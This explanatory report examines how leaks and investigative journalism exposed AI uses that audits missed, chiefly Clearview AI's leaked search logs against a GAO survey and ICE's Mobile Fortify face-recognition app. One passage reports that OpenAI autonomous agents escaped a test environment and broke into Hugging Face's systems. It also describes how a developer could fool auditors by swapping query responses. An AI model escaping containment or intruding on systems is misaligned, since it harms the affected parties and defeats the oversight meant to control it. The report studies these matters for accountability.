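# What Leaks and Investigative Journalism Have Revealed About AI in Use That Audits Missed

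## What are AI audits and disclosure rules, and how do leaks differ from them?

Police forces, armies, welfare offices and technology companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify faces, select people for investigation and talk to the public. Outsiders learn what these systems do mainly through official channels and leaks. The official channels are AI audits, which are structured examinations of a system or its use against stated criteria, and disclosure rules, which require an organisation to publish or file facts about its systems. A leak is non-public information that reaches reporters without the owner's permission. Much of what the public knows about AI in surveillance and war came from leaks, sometimes after an audit had reported something different and sometimes where no audit had taken place.

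"Audit" has no single agreed meaning in this field. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. Their standard of independence is fairly low, since a company's own staff can audit its product if they work separately from the engineers who built it. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) contrasts an audit with a published code of conduct, which commits a company to good behaviour without showing that it meets any baseline. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say an audit may combine evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, with verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true.

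Work called an AI audit may not meet the conditions for a proper one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. It lists the conditions for a proper audit as an independent auditor, a set standard, and attention to the risks of the whole system. Most of the audits it reviewed had no outside auditor, and over 66% were concepts or proposals.

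### Who carries out an audit

In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024), Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues sort auditors by their relation to the developer. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks its own system. In a second-party audit, it pays a contractor to do so. A third-party auditor has no contract with the developer and may be a regulator, a university researcher, a campaign group or a journalist. Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, call a hired firm an internal auditor, because a contract ties it to the company it examines.

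In-house auditors have the best access. They can examine a system before launch and read files that no outsider sees. But they have trouble persuading managers to act on what they find, and Birhane and colleagues note that they also risk retaliation and censorship.

An outside firm hired to audit a company has some independence, but the client often sets the questions. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its early-career hiring tools and defined the scope itself. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. In a commissioned review like this one, the company pays and controls both scope and publication. Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which a contractor caters to the client's interests and the client gets a respectable-looking document.

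Regulators can require organisations to answer their questions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reads documents, runs tests and interviews key staff, then grades an organisation on a four-step scale from "high" to "very limited" assurance. Regulators' audits tend to focus more on whether an organisation follows the required procedures than on the results for the people affected. Government auditors do a related job inside the state. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general of federal departments advise Congress on how well agencies are working (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2021).

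Academics and civil-society groups choose their own targets and publish what they like. The Citizen Lab, a research group, takes apart the software on activists' phones. The American Civil Liberties Union analyses data that it scrapes from websites or requests from public bodies. These outsiders mostly lack inside access, and the companies they criticise can dispute their methods or retaliate.

Even auditors invited in by a company may see very little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe one such case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Autonomous agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model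 involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues also ran simulations to find out how limited access affects an audit. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and had an automated auditor estimate how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and computing power helped the auditor more than seeing the model's internals did. But when the simulated developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input, the auditor needed to see inside the model to catch the swap. So an outsider with enough queries can measure an honest company's system reasonably well, but a company that doctors its answers has a good chance of fooling anyone who sees only the answers.

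### What an audit examines

Most academic audits test a product or a model to measure how often it errs and for whom. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and found some form of the word "bias" in the abstracts of 32.5% of the product-level audits. Fewer studies examine the datasets that developers use to train or test their models.

Other audits mainly examine the organisation rather than the model. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who work at the audit firm BABL AI, draws on financial auditing to assess whether an organisation can govern its algorithms so as to limit harm. A clean result means that suitable rules and responsibilities exist, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular officer or caseworker did with the software on a particular day.

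Audits of actual use are the rarest. Birhane and colleagues call the broadest of them "ecosystem audits" and counted 15 abstracts describing them. In one, researchers held workshops with front-line child welfare workers and with families whose cases an algorithm had affected. Such workshops take time and cooperation, and they produce findings that no test of the software could.

An invented example shows how much these kinds of audit can miss between them. In it, a hospital buys face recognition software to open locked doors for its staff. When a nurse presents a badge, the software compares the nurse's face with the one photograph on file for that badge. A hired firm tests the software, finds that it wrongly accepts a stranger once in 100,000 comparisons, and passes it. A year later, the security office starts using the same software to identify people on the car-park cameras, comparing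 each image with 200,000 photographs of past patients. This is a face recognition search, which compares one face with many to find likely matches. At the tested error rate, each search would return two false matches on average (200,000 divided by 100,000), and probably more because the car-park images are dark and blurred. Nobody falsified the test, and its result is still correct for the doors, but it gives no assurance about the car park.

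Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error", in which someone examines one component and treats the finding as if it covered the whole system and the organisation around it. They add that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks of the audit, as developers change models, the surrounding software and the ways people use it. They are writing about the companies that build the most advanced AI, but the hospital has the same problem at a slower pace.

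### Disclosure rules

Under a disclosure rule, the organisation that runs a system writes the account of it. Often nobody checks the account before it appears.

Disclosure usually takes the form of a register, an inventory or an impact assessment. A register is a public database with an entry for each system. An inventory lists everything an organisation uses. US federal agencies, for example, must publish an AI use-case inventory every year. An impact assessment, which an organisation should write before it uses a system, sets out the likely harms and the safeguards against them. The European Union's AI Act requires impact assessments for police uses that it classes as high-risk. Some laws also require a report after something has gone wrong, but a narrow definition can exclude serious events. The OpenAI breach, for example, did not trigger California's reporting duty, according to Goyal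 and colleagues.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the UK's register of public-sector algorithms held only two records from police forces as of 2025, because forces are not required to file. A resident who finds no entry for the local force cannot tell whether it uses no AI or has not filed a record.

Full registers would still leave gaps. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most advanced systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They therefore want auditors who can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Leaks are valuable partly for the same reason, since they can show outsiders working papers that the organisation has not edited for an audience.

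### How reporters get evidence

Investigative reporting is journalism that establishes facts someone wants hidden. Leaks are one of its raw materials, and they come in three sorts.

The most familiar leaks are documents, such as emails, contracts, manuals or customer lists, that an insider passes on or a hacker takes. An exposed database may involve no leaker, because a researcher or reporter can come across a server that an organisation has left open to the internet. The contents can be vast and are often dull, which makes them hard to fake but also hard to interpret. Insiders who built or used a system may also describe it to a reporter, sometimes with no documents to support their account.

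An insider who takes a concern to a regulator through a protected channel is a whistleblower but not a leaker in this sense, because the information has not gone to reporters. Such channels are patchy in the AI industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that in 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter arguing for a "right to warn" about the technology. The report also discusses extending legal protection beyond employees to contractors and third parties, which could strengthen accountability but would also cost developers more.

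Much good reporting on AI uses no leaks. Reporters and campaigners file requests under public records laws, and a contract that an agency hands over in reply is a lawful disclosure, even if the agency was reluctant. Legal action can also force disclosure, as when the British legal non-profit Foxglove secured the release of the government's contracts with companies for handling health-service data during the Covid-19 pandemic. Journalists also run their own statistical tests. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool for scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The Markup, another newsroom, trained a model to predict where products would appear in Amazon's rankings, and in a separate project it gathered data that volunteers donated from their Facebook accounts. Birhane and colleagues reasonably count this testing as auditing. Reporting on European welfare algorithms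 has relied heavily on records requests and statistical tests, and those cases should not be described as leaks.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies, and their distinction helps to classify all these methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress acts on its own initiative and "examines a sample of executive-agency activities", hoping to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse agencies of violating the law's purposes, and seek a remedy. Wilhelm and colleagues cite yearly budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Their example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while on waiting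 lists for government hospitals, and Congress responded with investigations and a new law.

Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. In the university lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik summarises the argument that patrols are costly, whereas alarms pass the cost of monitoring to outsiders and direct politicians to the problems voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies were highly accountable, even though Congress seemed to inspect them little.

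A scheduled audit by a regulator or a government auditor can find problems that nobody has complained about, but only within the sample the auditor examines. Complaints, lawsuits and news stories alert people to problems without waiting for an audit. Although disclosure rules resemble audit paperwork, much of their use is in helping residents raise concerns, because a register or an impact assessment gives them something to object to.

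Leaks can also serve as fire alarms, but McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind procedures that a legislature creates on purpose, while a leaker typically acts outside any procedure, often at the risk of dismissal or prosecution. Overseers depend more on leakers when an activity is more secret. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, make this argument about intelligence agencies, where few outsiders know enough to raise an alarm. They rank leaks to the media among the most important forms of fire alarm oversight there, and cite the *New York Times* report that revealed the National Security Agency's monitoring of international calls and emails without warrants.

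Grossman and Simon's reasoning applies to many uses of AI. A person whose photograph the police ran through a face recognition search will usually never learn of it, and so cannot complain. When alarms are this hard to raise, their absence is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. For the same reason, Grossman and Simon consider a system that relies on alarms inadequate for secret work, however valuable an individual leak may be.

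### Failed audits and absent audits

When a leak reveals more than the official account of a system, sometimes an audit has failed, meaning that someone examined the matter in question and reached a wrong or badly incomplete conclusion. The auditor may have drawn the wrong sample or relied on self-reporting, in which the audited body answers questions about itself and nobody tests the answers. In other cases there was no audit, because no law required one, an exemption applied, or the system's owner refused access.

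A failed audit calls for better methods or deeper access. Better methods don't help where auditors have no right of access. Those cases need a legal duty to allow audits, or someone with the power to enforce that duty.

The hospital's case could be either a failed audit or a use of AI that nobody audited. If the hired firm's test of the doors was the only examination, nobody had audited the car-park searches, and the firm did nothing wrong. If a regulator had asked the hospital to list every use it made of face recognition, received a list that mentioned only the doors, and closed the file, that would be a failed audit. The leaked emails from the security office would expose the searches in both cases, but the emails alone would not show which had happened. To find out, one has to know what the auditors were asked to examine, when they examined it, and whose account they relied on. Every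 leak about AI raises the same question of whether an auditor looked and missed the problem or nobody looked.

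## How did a leaked customer list contradict a US government audit of Clearview AI?

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells police a face recognition search of billions of photographs that it copied from the internet. In the spring and summer of 2021, reporters and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, each published an account of which US public bodies had used the service. The reporters relied on the company's leaked records, while the GAO relied on what the agencies told it. The two accounts covered almost the same two years but disagreed about five federal agencies.

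### The product and the free trials

In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), GAO described how a Clearview search works. An officer with an account uploads a photo of an unknown person from a phone or computer. The software turns the face into a template, a mathematical representation of the photo, and scores how similar it is to the templates of other photos. The officer then sees the most likely matches, with links to the web pages they came from, such as a Facebook profile. Clearview told GAO that it had gathered about 3 billion photos. Older police systems search pictures that the state already holds, such as mugshots, and the FBI's system has over 40 million pictures. Clearview's search can find people who have never been arrested, if someone has posted a picture of them.

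Clearview was little known until January 2020, when Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* investigation, *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement* (2020), described the app and the scraped database behind it. DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020), a summary from the same day, reported that Clearview had been selling to local police for at least two years. While Hill was reporting the story, Clearview's website gave an office address that did not exist, and the company, which logged its customers' searches, watched for officers who uploaded Hill's photograph.

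Police forces normally buy software through a procurement process that leaves a contract, an invoice and a signature. Clearview also offered free trials directly to individual officers, most of them lasting 30 days with unlimited searches. It told police in Lakeland, Florida, "No strings attached" in a November 2019 email, one of those BuzzFeed News obtained through more than 140 public records requests. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, any officer could sign up without a superior's approval, and the company suggested trying the software on friends and family. Clearview therefore had a record of officers who signed up, but their departments often did not.

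### The leaked records

In late February 2020 Clearview told the Daily Beast that an intruder had accessed its customer list. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2020) wrote that someone had reportedly obtained the list through a security flaw in Clearview's platform. That week BuzzFeed News described internal logs it had received from a source who feared retribution.

The logs covered about 2,900 institutions. The reporters counted only the 2,228 organisations, in 27 countries, that had at least one account and one search. Together these had run nearly 500,000 searches, and most of the organisations had used free trials. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had said on television that month that the product was "strictly for law enforcement", but more than 200 companies had accounts, including Walmart and Bank of America. Officers of the New York Police Department had run over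 11,000 searches, although the department had no contract with Clearview and had not authorised its use. Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, disputed details but conceded that the information came from the company, replying that there were "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information".

By April 2021 the reporters had contacted all 1,803 US public bodies in the data whose staff appeared to have run a search. More than 7,000 people linked to these bodies had run almost 340,000 searches between 2018 and February 2020. BuzzFeed News received confirmation from 337 bodies and denials from 210, while 1,159 did not reply.

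Of the organisations that replied, 69 at first denied any use, then looked further and found that their staff had used Clearview. A captain in Chula Vista, California, said, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own." A small number had, and used the trial to investigate threats against schools. Police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied using it before finding that one officer had run nearly 800 searches. In Alameda, California, officers kept searching for at least two months after the city's elected leaders voted to ban face recognition. These officials were not necessarily lying, because they were answering for software their organisation had bought and approved, which did not include Clearview.

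Police reports might not have revealed the searches either. An officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a counterpart in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports or keep the wording vague, and the counterpart replied that "investigative techniques" would be enough.

BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* describes the data's weaknesses alongside a searchable table. Clearview would neither confirm nor dispute the data. Some names were misspelled and some organisations were listed in the wrong state, and the reporters removed any organisation they could not confirm existed. Some searches were only tests. An entry in the table means that someone associated with an agency apparently ran a search, not that the agency adopted the software. Even so, the 337 confirmations, many from organisations with good reason to deny it, make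 it very unlikely that the data was invented or badly wrong overall, though it could still be wrong about any one agency.

### GAO's questionnaire

GAO began its audit in August 2019 at the request of members of Congress, before the public had heard much about Clearview. In Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021), Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible, described the aim as getting the "lay of the land" in federal policing. Between April and November 2020, GAO emailed a questionnaire to 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. GAO asked each agency whether it had owned a face recognition system since January 2015, and whether it had used anyone else's between April 2018 and March 2020.

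All 42 agencies answered. Twenty had owned or used a facial recognition system, and ten of those named Clearview, including the FBI, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). GAO issued a fuller version of its report in April 2021 but kept it from the public because agencies considered parts of it sensitive. It published the results in June.

For *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*, BuzzFeed News reporters compared the published answers with the leaked data and identified five agencies that had told GAO they did not use Clearview but whose staff appeared in the company's records.

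| Agency that reported no use of Clearview to GAO | Searches in the leaked data | Reply to reporters in spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration | 101–500 | None |
| Internal Revenue Service, Criminal Investigation | 101–500 | Acknowledged that some staff may have tried it |
| US Capitol Police | 51–100 | None |
| US Probation: Utah, Eastern New York and Western North Carolina | 11–50 in each district | None |
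| US Probation: Middle Florida | More than 51 | Knew of no staff using it |
| Pentagon Force Protection Agency | 1–5 | Acknowledged that some staff may have tried it |

The numbers are small beside the FBI's roughly 5,800 searches. But if the leaked data is right about all five agencies, at least 15 of the surveyed agencies had staff using Clearview, and GAO's questionnaire missed a third of them.

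The discrepancy arose because the audit relied on the agencies' own answers. When the reporters asked about it, a GAO spokesperson said the agencies had "self-reported" and had been able to correct their answers several times before publication.

GAO checked the agencies' answers for contradictions, interviewed officials at the 20 agencies that reported having the technology, and searched federal contracting records, agency websites and privacy documents. Those checks would catch an agency that had bought a system and forgotten to report it. But a free trial produces no contract, and an agency that does not know about a trial will not have written a privacy document about it. Because GAO interviewed only agencies that had reported having the technology, the interviews would have missed any agency that wrongly denied using it.

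Clearview had the best evidence, its search logs. GAO was in touch with the company and received its technical comments on a draft. GAO's published method does not include a comparison with the logs, although BuzzFeed News had been reporting on them since before GAO sent its first questionnaire.

GAO acknowledged that, when it tested the questionnaire, some agencies warned that they could not guarantee their answers about other organisations' systems, because they did not track that use and staff had to rely on memory. GAO responded by shortening the period those questions covered from five years to two. One agency followed the same pattern as Chula Vista and Tacoma. It told GAO that its employees used no outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

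GAO then found that 13 of the 14 agencies that reported using systems owned by states, cities or companies in criminal investigations had no way of knowing which of these systems their staff were using. The tax investigators said they did not track systems they did not own. ICE was the exception, but it was still building its tracking process in November 2020.

This finding directly explains only two of the five wrong answers, although reporters and critics have treated it as the explanation for all five. Only the Capitol Police and the tax investigators were among the 13. GAO chose which agencies to ask about tracking based on their first round of answers. It didn't ask the Transportation Security Administration or the Pentagon police, because they had reported using only federal systems. It also didn't ask the probation service, which had reported using face recognition to check on people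 under supervision and not in criminal investigations. An agency that wrongly denied using outside systems was therefore never asked the question that might have exposed the mistake. It is reasonable to suspect that the other three agencies had the same problem as the 13, but GAO did not establish this.

### Could both accounts be right?

The most charitable explanation is that the five agencies did not count brief trials as use, while the leaked data included them. If one Pentagon police officer tried the app on a colleague's face and never opened it again, a manager might honestly say that the agency did not use Clearview.

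GAO's definitions rule out the possibility that small or informal use fell outside its questions. GAO counted an agency as having used a company's system if the agency's "offices, employees, or contractors" had submitted photos for a search, and it instructed each agency to answer for all of these people. Free trials also counted, and ten agencies reported using commercial services on that basis. The US Park Police reported asking a state agency to help identify a dead person, a search the state agency had run on its own free trial. Other agencies clearly understood that they should report small and informal use.

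Two stronger explanations could still reconcile the agencies' answers with the leaked data. GAO asked about April 2018 onwards, while the leaked data starts at some point in 2018, so searches from the first three months of that year could appear in the leak but fall outside GAO's question. That could conceivably explain the Pentagon's handful of searches, but it is a poor explanation for several hundred, because Clearview's free-trial campaign was at its height in late 2019. The leaked data could also have listed a person under the wrong agency. But in April, two months before GAO published, the tax investigators acknowledged that the data showed a "small number of instances" of people within or related to the division using Clearview on a trial. Their "no" was therefore wrong by GAO's definition, and they had reason to know it before the report came out.

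Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told BuzzFeed News that GAO's work was "not a full audit" and that the agencies' caveats gave them plenty of room to hide things. This is a little harsh, since GAO conducted a performance audit under government standards and found the underlying weakness, that agencies did not know what their own staff were doing. But GAO then published the agencies' answers in a table where a dash meant that an agency "did not use" a system. Given what GAO had learned about the agencies' record-keeping, the evidence supported only "reported no use".

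### What GAO found when it went back

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covered fewer agencies than the earlier survey, seven in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, but examined training records and account lists as well as answers. Headquarters officials at three of them, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Secret Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), had been unaware that staff were using face recognition services, because the staff had free-trial accounts. The officials told staff to stop once they found out. All three agencies had reported using Clearview in the earlier survey, so an agency's answer could depend on whether someone at headquarters happened to discover the accounts.

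GAO counted about 63,000 searches on commercial and non-profit services between October 2019 and March 2022, and called this an undercount. The FBI could not account for all of its searches, and CBP had no figures. CBP named two services for the period, neither of them Clearview. But in the earlier survey it had acknowledged using Clearview, and the leaked data attributes nearly 7,500 searches to its staff by early 2020. These accounts are consistent if those searches all came before October 2019 or were unrelated to criminal investigations, but that can't be checked without the logs.

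By checking records, GAO also caught an error that a questionnaire would have missed. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI Ethics Council, an internal review body, that staff in one unit had to take training before using Clearview. The council, which also relied on self-reporting, approved the use partly for that reason. The training was not in fact required, and 10 of the 196 FBI staff who had accessed Clearview had completed face recognition training.

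GAO's recommendations have had a fair amount of effect, though slowly. In 2021 it made 26, asking 13 agencies to track which outside systems their staff used and then assess the risks. According to GAO, agencies had carried out 17 by March 2026. Four more lapsed because the agencies, including the Capitol Police and the tax investigators, had stopped using outside systems or said they had no plans to use them. Five remain open, four of them at ATF and DEA, which paused work on their own rules when the Justice Department put its final face recognition policy on hold. The US Marshals Service found that it could cut its active Clearview accounts from 103 to three.

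### The accuracy panel

Clearview did have an outside test to show customers, but it measured accuracy. In October 2019, *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019) described the test, which the three had carried out as an independent panel. Jonathan Lippman is a former chief judge of New York State, Nicholas Cassimatis had led Samsung's AI research in North America, and Aaron Renn writes about cities. They said they had used the same basic method as the ACLU's 2018 test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software.

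The ACLU had used Rekognition to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with a database of arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Clearview's panel added state legislators from Texas and California, for a total of 834 politicians, and ran their photos against the company's own database. The panel reported 100% accuracy, and Clearview said the result held across all racial and demographic groups (The Next Web, 2020).

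Ton-That defended the comparison, telling BuzzFeed News that Clearview's test was harder because its database was over 100,000 times larger than the ACLU's. A larger database does create more chances of a false match, but changing the database also changed what the test measured. The ACLU searched for politicians among arrest photos, where almost any match had to be a mistake. Clearview searched for them among photos scraped from the web, which include many good portraits of politicians. The panel therefore mainly tested whether the software could find well-photographed people who were already in the database. The test provided little evidence about the risk that matters most to an innocent person, which is that police search for someone who is not in the database and the software returns a lookalike.

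The ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn't Make Your Face Surveillance Product...* rejected the comparison. Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objected in Engadget (2020) that 834 politicians could not represent every ethnicity. Most of the panel also had no direct expertise in face recognition. Clearview still advertised the panel's work on its website, and in May 2020 its lawyer, Ekeland, attached the report to a letter answering questions from Senator Edward Markey.

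BuzzFeed News reporters ran their own small test through a source with access to the app, who made more than 30 searches, some using computer-generated faces. They reported that the app matched two of these faces, a woman and a girl of colour, to real people but found no matches for the artificial white faces. Two errors in so small a sample are too few to estimate an error rate, but they contradict a claim of perfect accuracy. Several police forces also told the reporters that Clearview did badly with grainy security footage, which is what detectives usually have.

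A proper independent test was available all along from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that has evaluated hundreds of commercial algorithms since 2000. In December 2019 NIST reported that many of the 189 algorithms it had tested made errors at different rates for people of different races, sexes and ages. Clearview did not submit its algorithm until late 2021, when it scored among the strongest. That result was much better evidence than the panel's, and some early criticism of the software's accuracy now looks dated. But NIST uses its own sets of photos, so its results do not show how well the software works with Clearview's scraped database or when an officer uploads a blurred picture.

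No accuracy test could have resolved the conflict between GAO's audit and the leaked data. Even if Clearview's searches had been perfectly accurate, the Alameda officers' conduct would have been no more lawful, and Chula Vista's records would have had the same gap. Clearview had commissioned a review of how well its software matched faces, but the people who needed an audit of who was searching for whom did not have one.

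### Fines and contracts

Regulators in several countries acted against Clearview's scraping. The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The UK Information Commissioner's Office announced in November 2021 that it intended to fine Clearview just over £17 million, but the actual penalty in May 2022 was about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned that penalty in October 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction over a foreign company serving foreign police. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that UK data protection law applied to Clearview and sent the company's appeal back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the case.

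In the US, limits came mostly from lawsuits and local rules. Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for trials after March 2020, and Utah passed a law barring state agencies from accepting free trials of face recognition. In May 2022 Clearview settled an ACLU suit brought under an Illinois privacy law. It agreed to stop selling most private companies access to its database and to stop giving officers trials without their employers' knowledge, the practice that had made the leaked list so surprising.

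Federal agencies have continued to sign ordinary contracts with Clearview. ICE signed one for $224,000 in August 2020 and another for $3.75 million in September 2025, when it already had its own face recognition app. CBP's field operations office told staff in 2024 to stop using commercial face recognition services, but in February 2026 CBP agreed to pay $225,000 for a year's access to Clearview.

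## How did leaked emails reveal a US face-recognition app before the official inventory did?

ICE already had a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, when it signed its 2025 contract with Clearview. An officer points a phone at someone's face or fingers, and the app searches government records for a match. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025. The public found out 37 days later, on 26 June, when the technology news site 404 Media reported on leaked ICE emails. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, did not list the app in its public AI use-case inventory until 28 January 2026, more than eight months after the launch.

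DHS knew about Mobile Fortify from the start, because it was an official tool that CBP developed and ICE announced to its own staff. With Clearview, headquarters often didn't know that officers were using it.

### How the app works

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* quoted an email to everyone in Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch of ICE that deports people. The email promised that the app would provide "real-time biometric identity verification" through an ICE phone's camera. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which logs changes in US immigration policy, ICE told these officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

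The app first sends a photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which normally checks the faces of people entering or leaving the country. If the service finds no match, the ICE officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. CBP runs the matching software, some of it from the Japanese company NEC, and the officer's phone displays the result.

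A match in the app can bring up a person's name, nationality and date of birth, and whether a judge has marked them for deportation. These details come from a user manual that 404 Media reported on in July 2025 and summarised in *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App*. The manual put the app's image bank at 200 million pictures. It also described a "super query" that searches several databases at once for people, vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion, perhaps because it counted everything in the government databases behind the app.

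ICE has told lawmakers that a face-recognition match is a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. But a match can at best link a person to a record, which may be out of date or belong to a lookalike, while a birth certificate is direct evidence of citizenship. CBP is more careful at the border, where its officers check identity documents when a match has a problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) compared the two agencies' practices in a letter to DHS's chief privacy officer, which 24 other organisations also signed. The signatories knew of no other US law enforcement agency that treated a face match as final.

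People cannot refuse a scan by ICE's app, and DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, including photos of US citizens and photos that match nothing. 404 Media learned this from an internal privacy analysis that it obtained through a public records request and described in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

### What the public learned, and when

| Event | Date | When the public learned of it | How |
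|---|---|---|---|
| DHS privacy officers screened the app | February or May 2025 | Around the end of October 2025 | Records request |
| ICE began using the app | 20 May 2025 | 26 June 2025 | Leaked emails |
| DHS launched a version for local police | 24 September 2025 | June 2026 | Records request |
| The app misidentified a woman in Oregon | About October 2025 | 19 January 2026 | Testimony obtained by 404 Media |
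| ICE's impact assessment was still unfinished | January 2026 | 28 January 2026 | Official inventory |

The leak came quickly, and DHS's own inventory later confirmed the central facts. Three Democrats on the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to DHS about the app after the manual came out, and indicated in their footnotes that they had a copy of a similar email.

The date of the privacy analysis is less certain. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates it to 1 February 2025, while EPIC's letter gives 12 May. DHS may have drafted it in February and approved it in May. Either way, before any officer used the app in the field, officials had written down how it would work, whom it would scan and how long it would keep the photos.

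### What the rules required

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment for many new systems that collect personal information. DHS first fills in a privacy threshold analysis, an internal form for deciding whether a full assessment is needed. According to EPIC, the form for Mobile Fortify recorded that an assessment was needed, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient".

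One of the existing documents was a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database. EPIC objected that the assessment covered people whom ICE was already investigating or trying to deport, whereas officers can use Mobile Fortify on anyone they meet. The objection is convincing because an assessment of taking a known suspect's fingerprints does not cover the risks of photographing a passer-by and keeping the picture for 15 years.

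The second, newer requirement came from an April 2025 White House budget office memo on AI in federal agencies, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Biometric identification by law enforcement is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test such a system, train its operators, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. They must also complete an AI impact assessment "before deploying" it, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system but works for the same agency.

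The budget office's memo gave agencies 365 days to put the minimum safeguards in place, and its table of deadlines applies that period to all of them. ICE launched the app 47 days into that period. Critics have nonetheless taken the words "before deploying" to mean that ICE broke the rule. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn't Do What DHS Says*, a hostile commentary, quotes a WIRED report that the budget office had issued this guidance before the app's launch.

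ICE probably did not have to complete an assessment until 3 April 2026, so launching the app without one ignored the memo's purpose but did not clearly breach its terms. The memo replaced a Biden-era one that had also required extra risk management for such uses, and the change gave agencies another year to comply. The table makes it hard to argue that this extra year applied only to documenting the safeguards and that a new system needed its assessment from the first day.

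Even after the deadline, the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone an officer has scanned cannot rely on it to demand an assessment. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

### What the inventory disclosed

An executive order in 2020 created the yearly inventories, and Congress later wrote them into law. The military and the intelligence agencies are exempt. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) notes that GAO found most of the early inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

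DHS could have listed the app earlier. GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* reports that the department revised its inventory in July 2025. By then officers had been using Mobile Fortify for at least six weeks and 404 Media had already written about it, but the revised inventory did not include the app. The omission may have been within the rules, because the July version was formally an update of the 2024 list and the budget office only encouraged agencies to keep their lists current between yearly editions.

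In its January 2026 entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE listed the app as deployed and high-impact, but the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process as in progress. ICE was also still working on "pre-deployment testing" eight months after deployment. It wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the assessment. ICE added that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models and referred readers to CBP, which has its own entry for the app. CBP claimed to have sufficient monitoring protocols, according to the WIRED report.

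The leaked emails revealed that the app existed and what it could do. The inventory added that ICE had not finished checking the app, which was not in the emails. It also gave the launch date, again missing from the emails, and, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* noted, officially confirmed the vendor for the first time.

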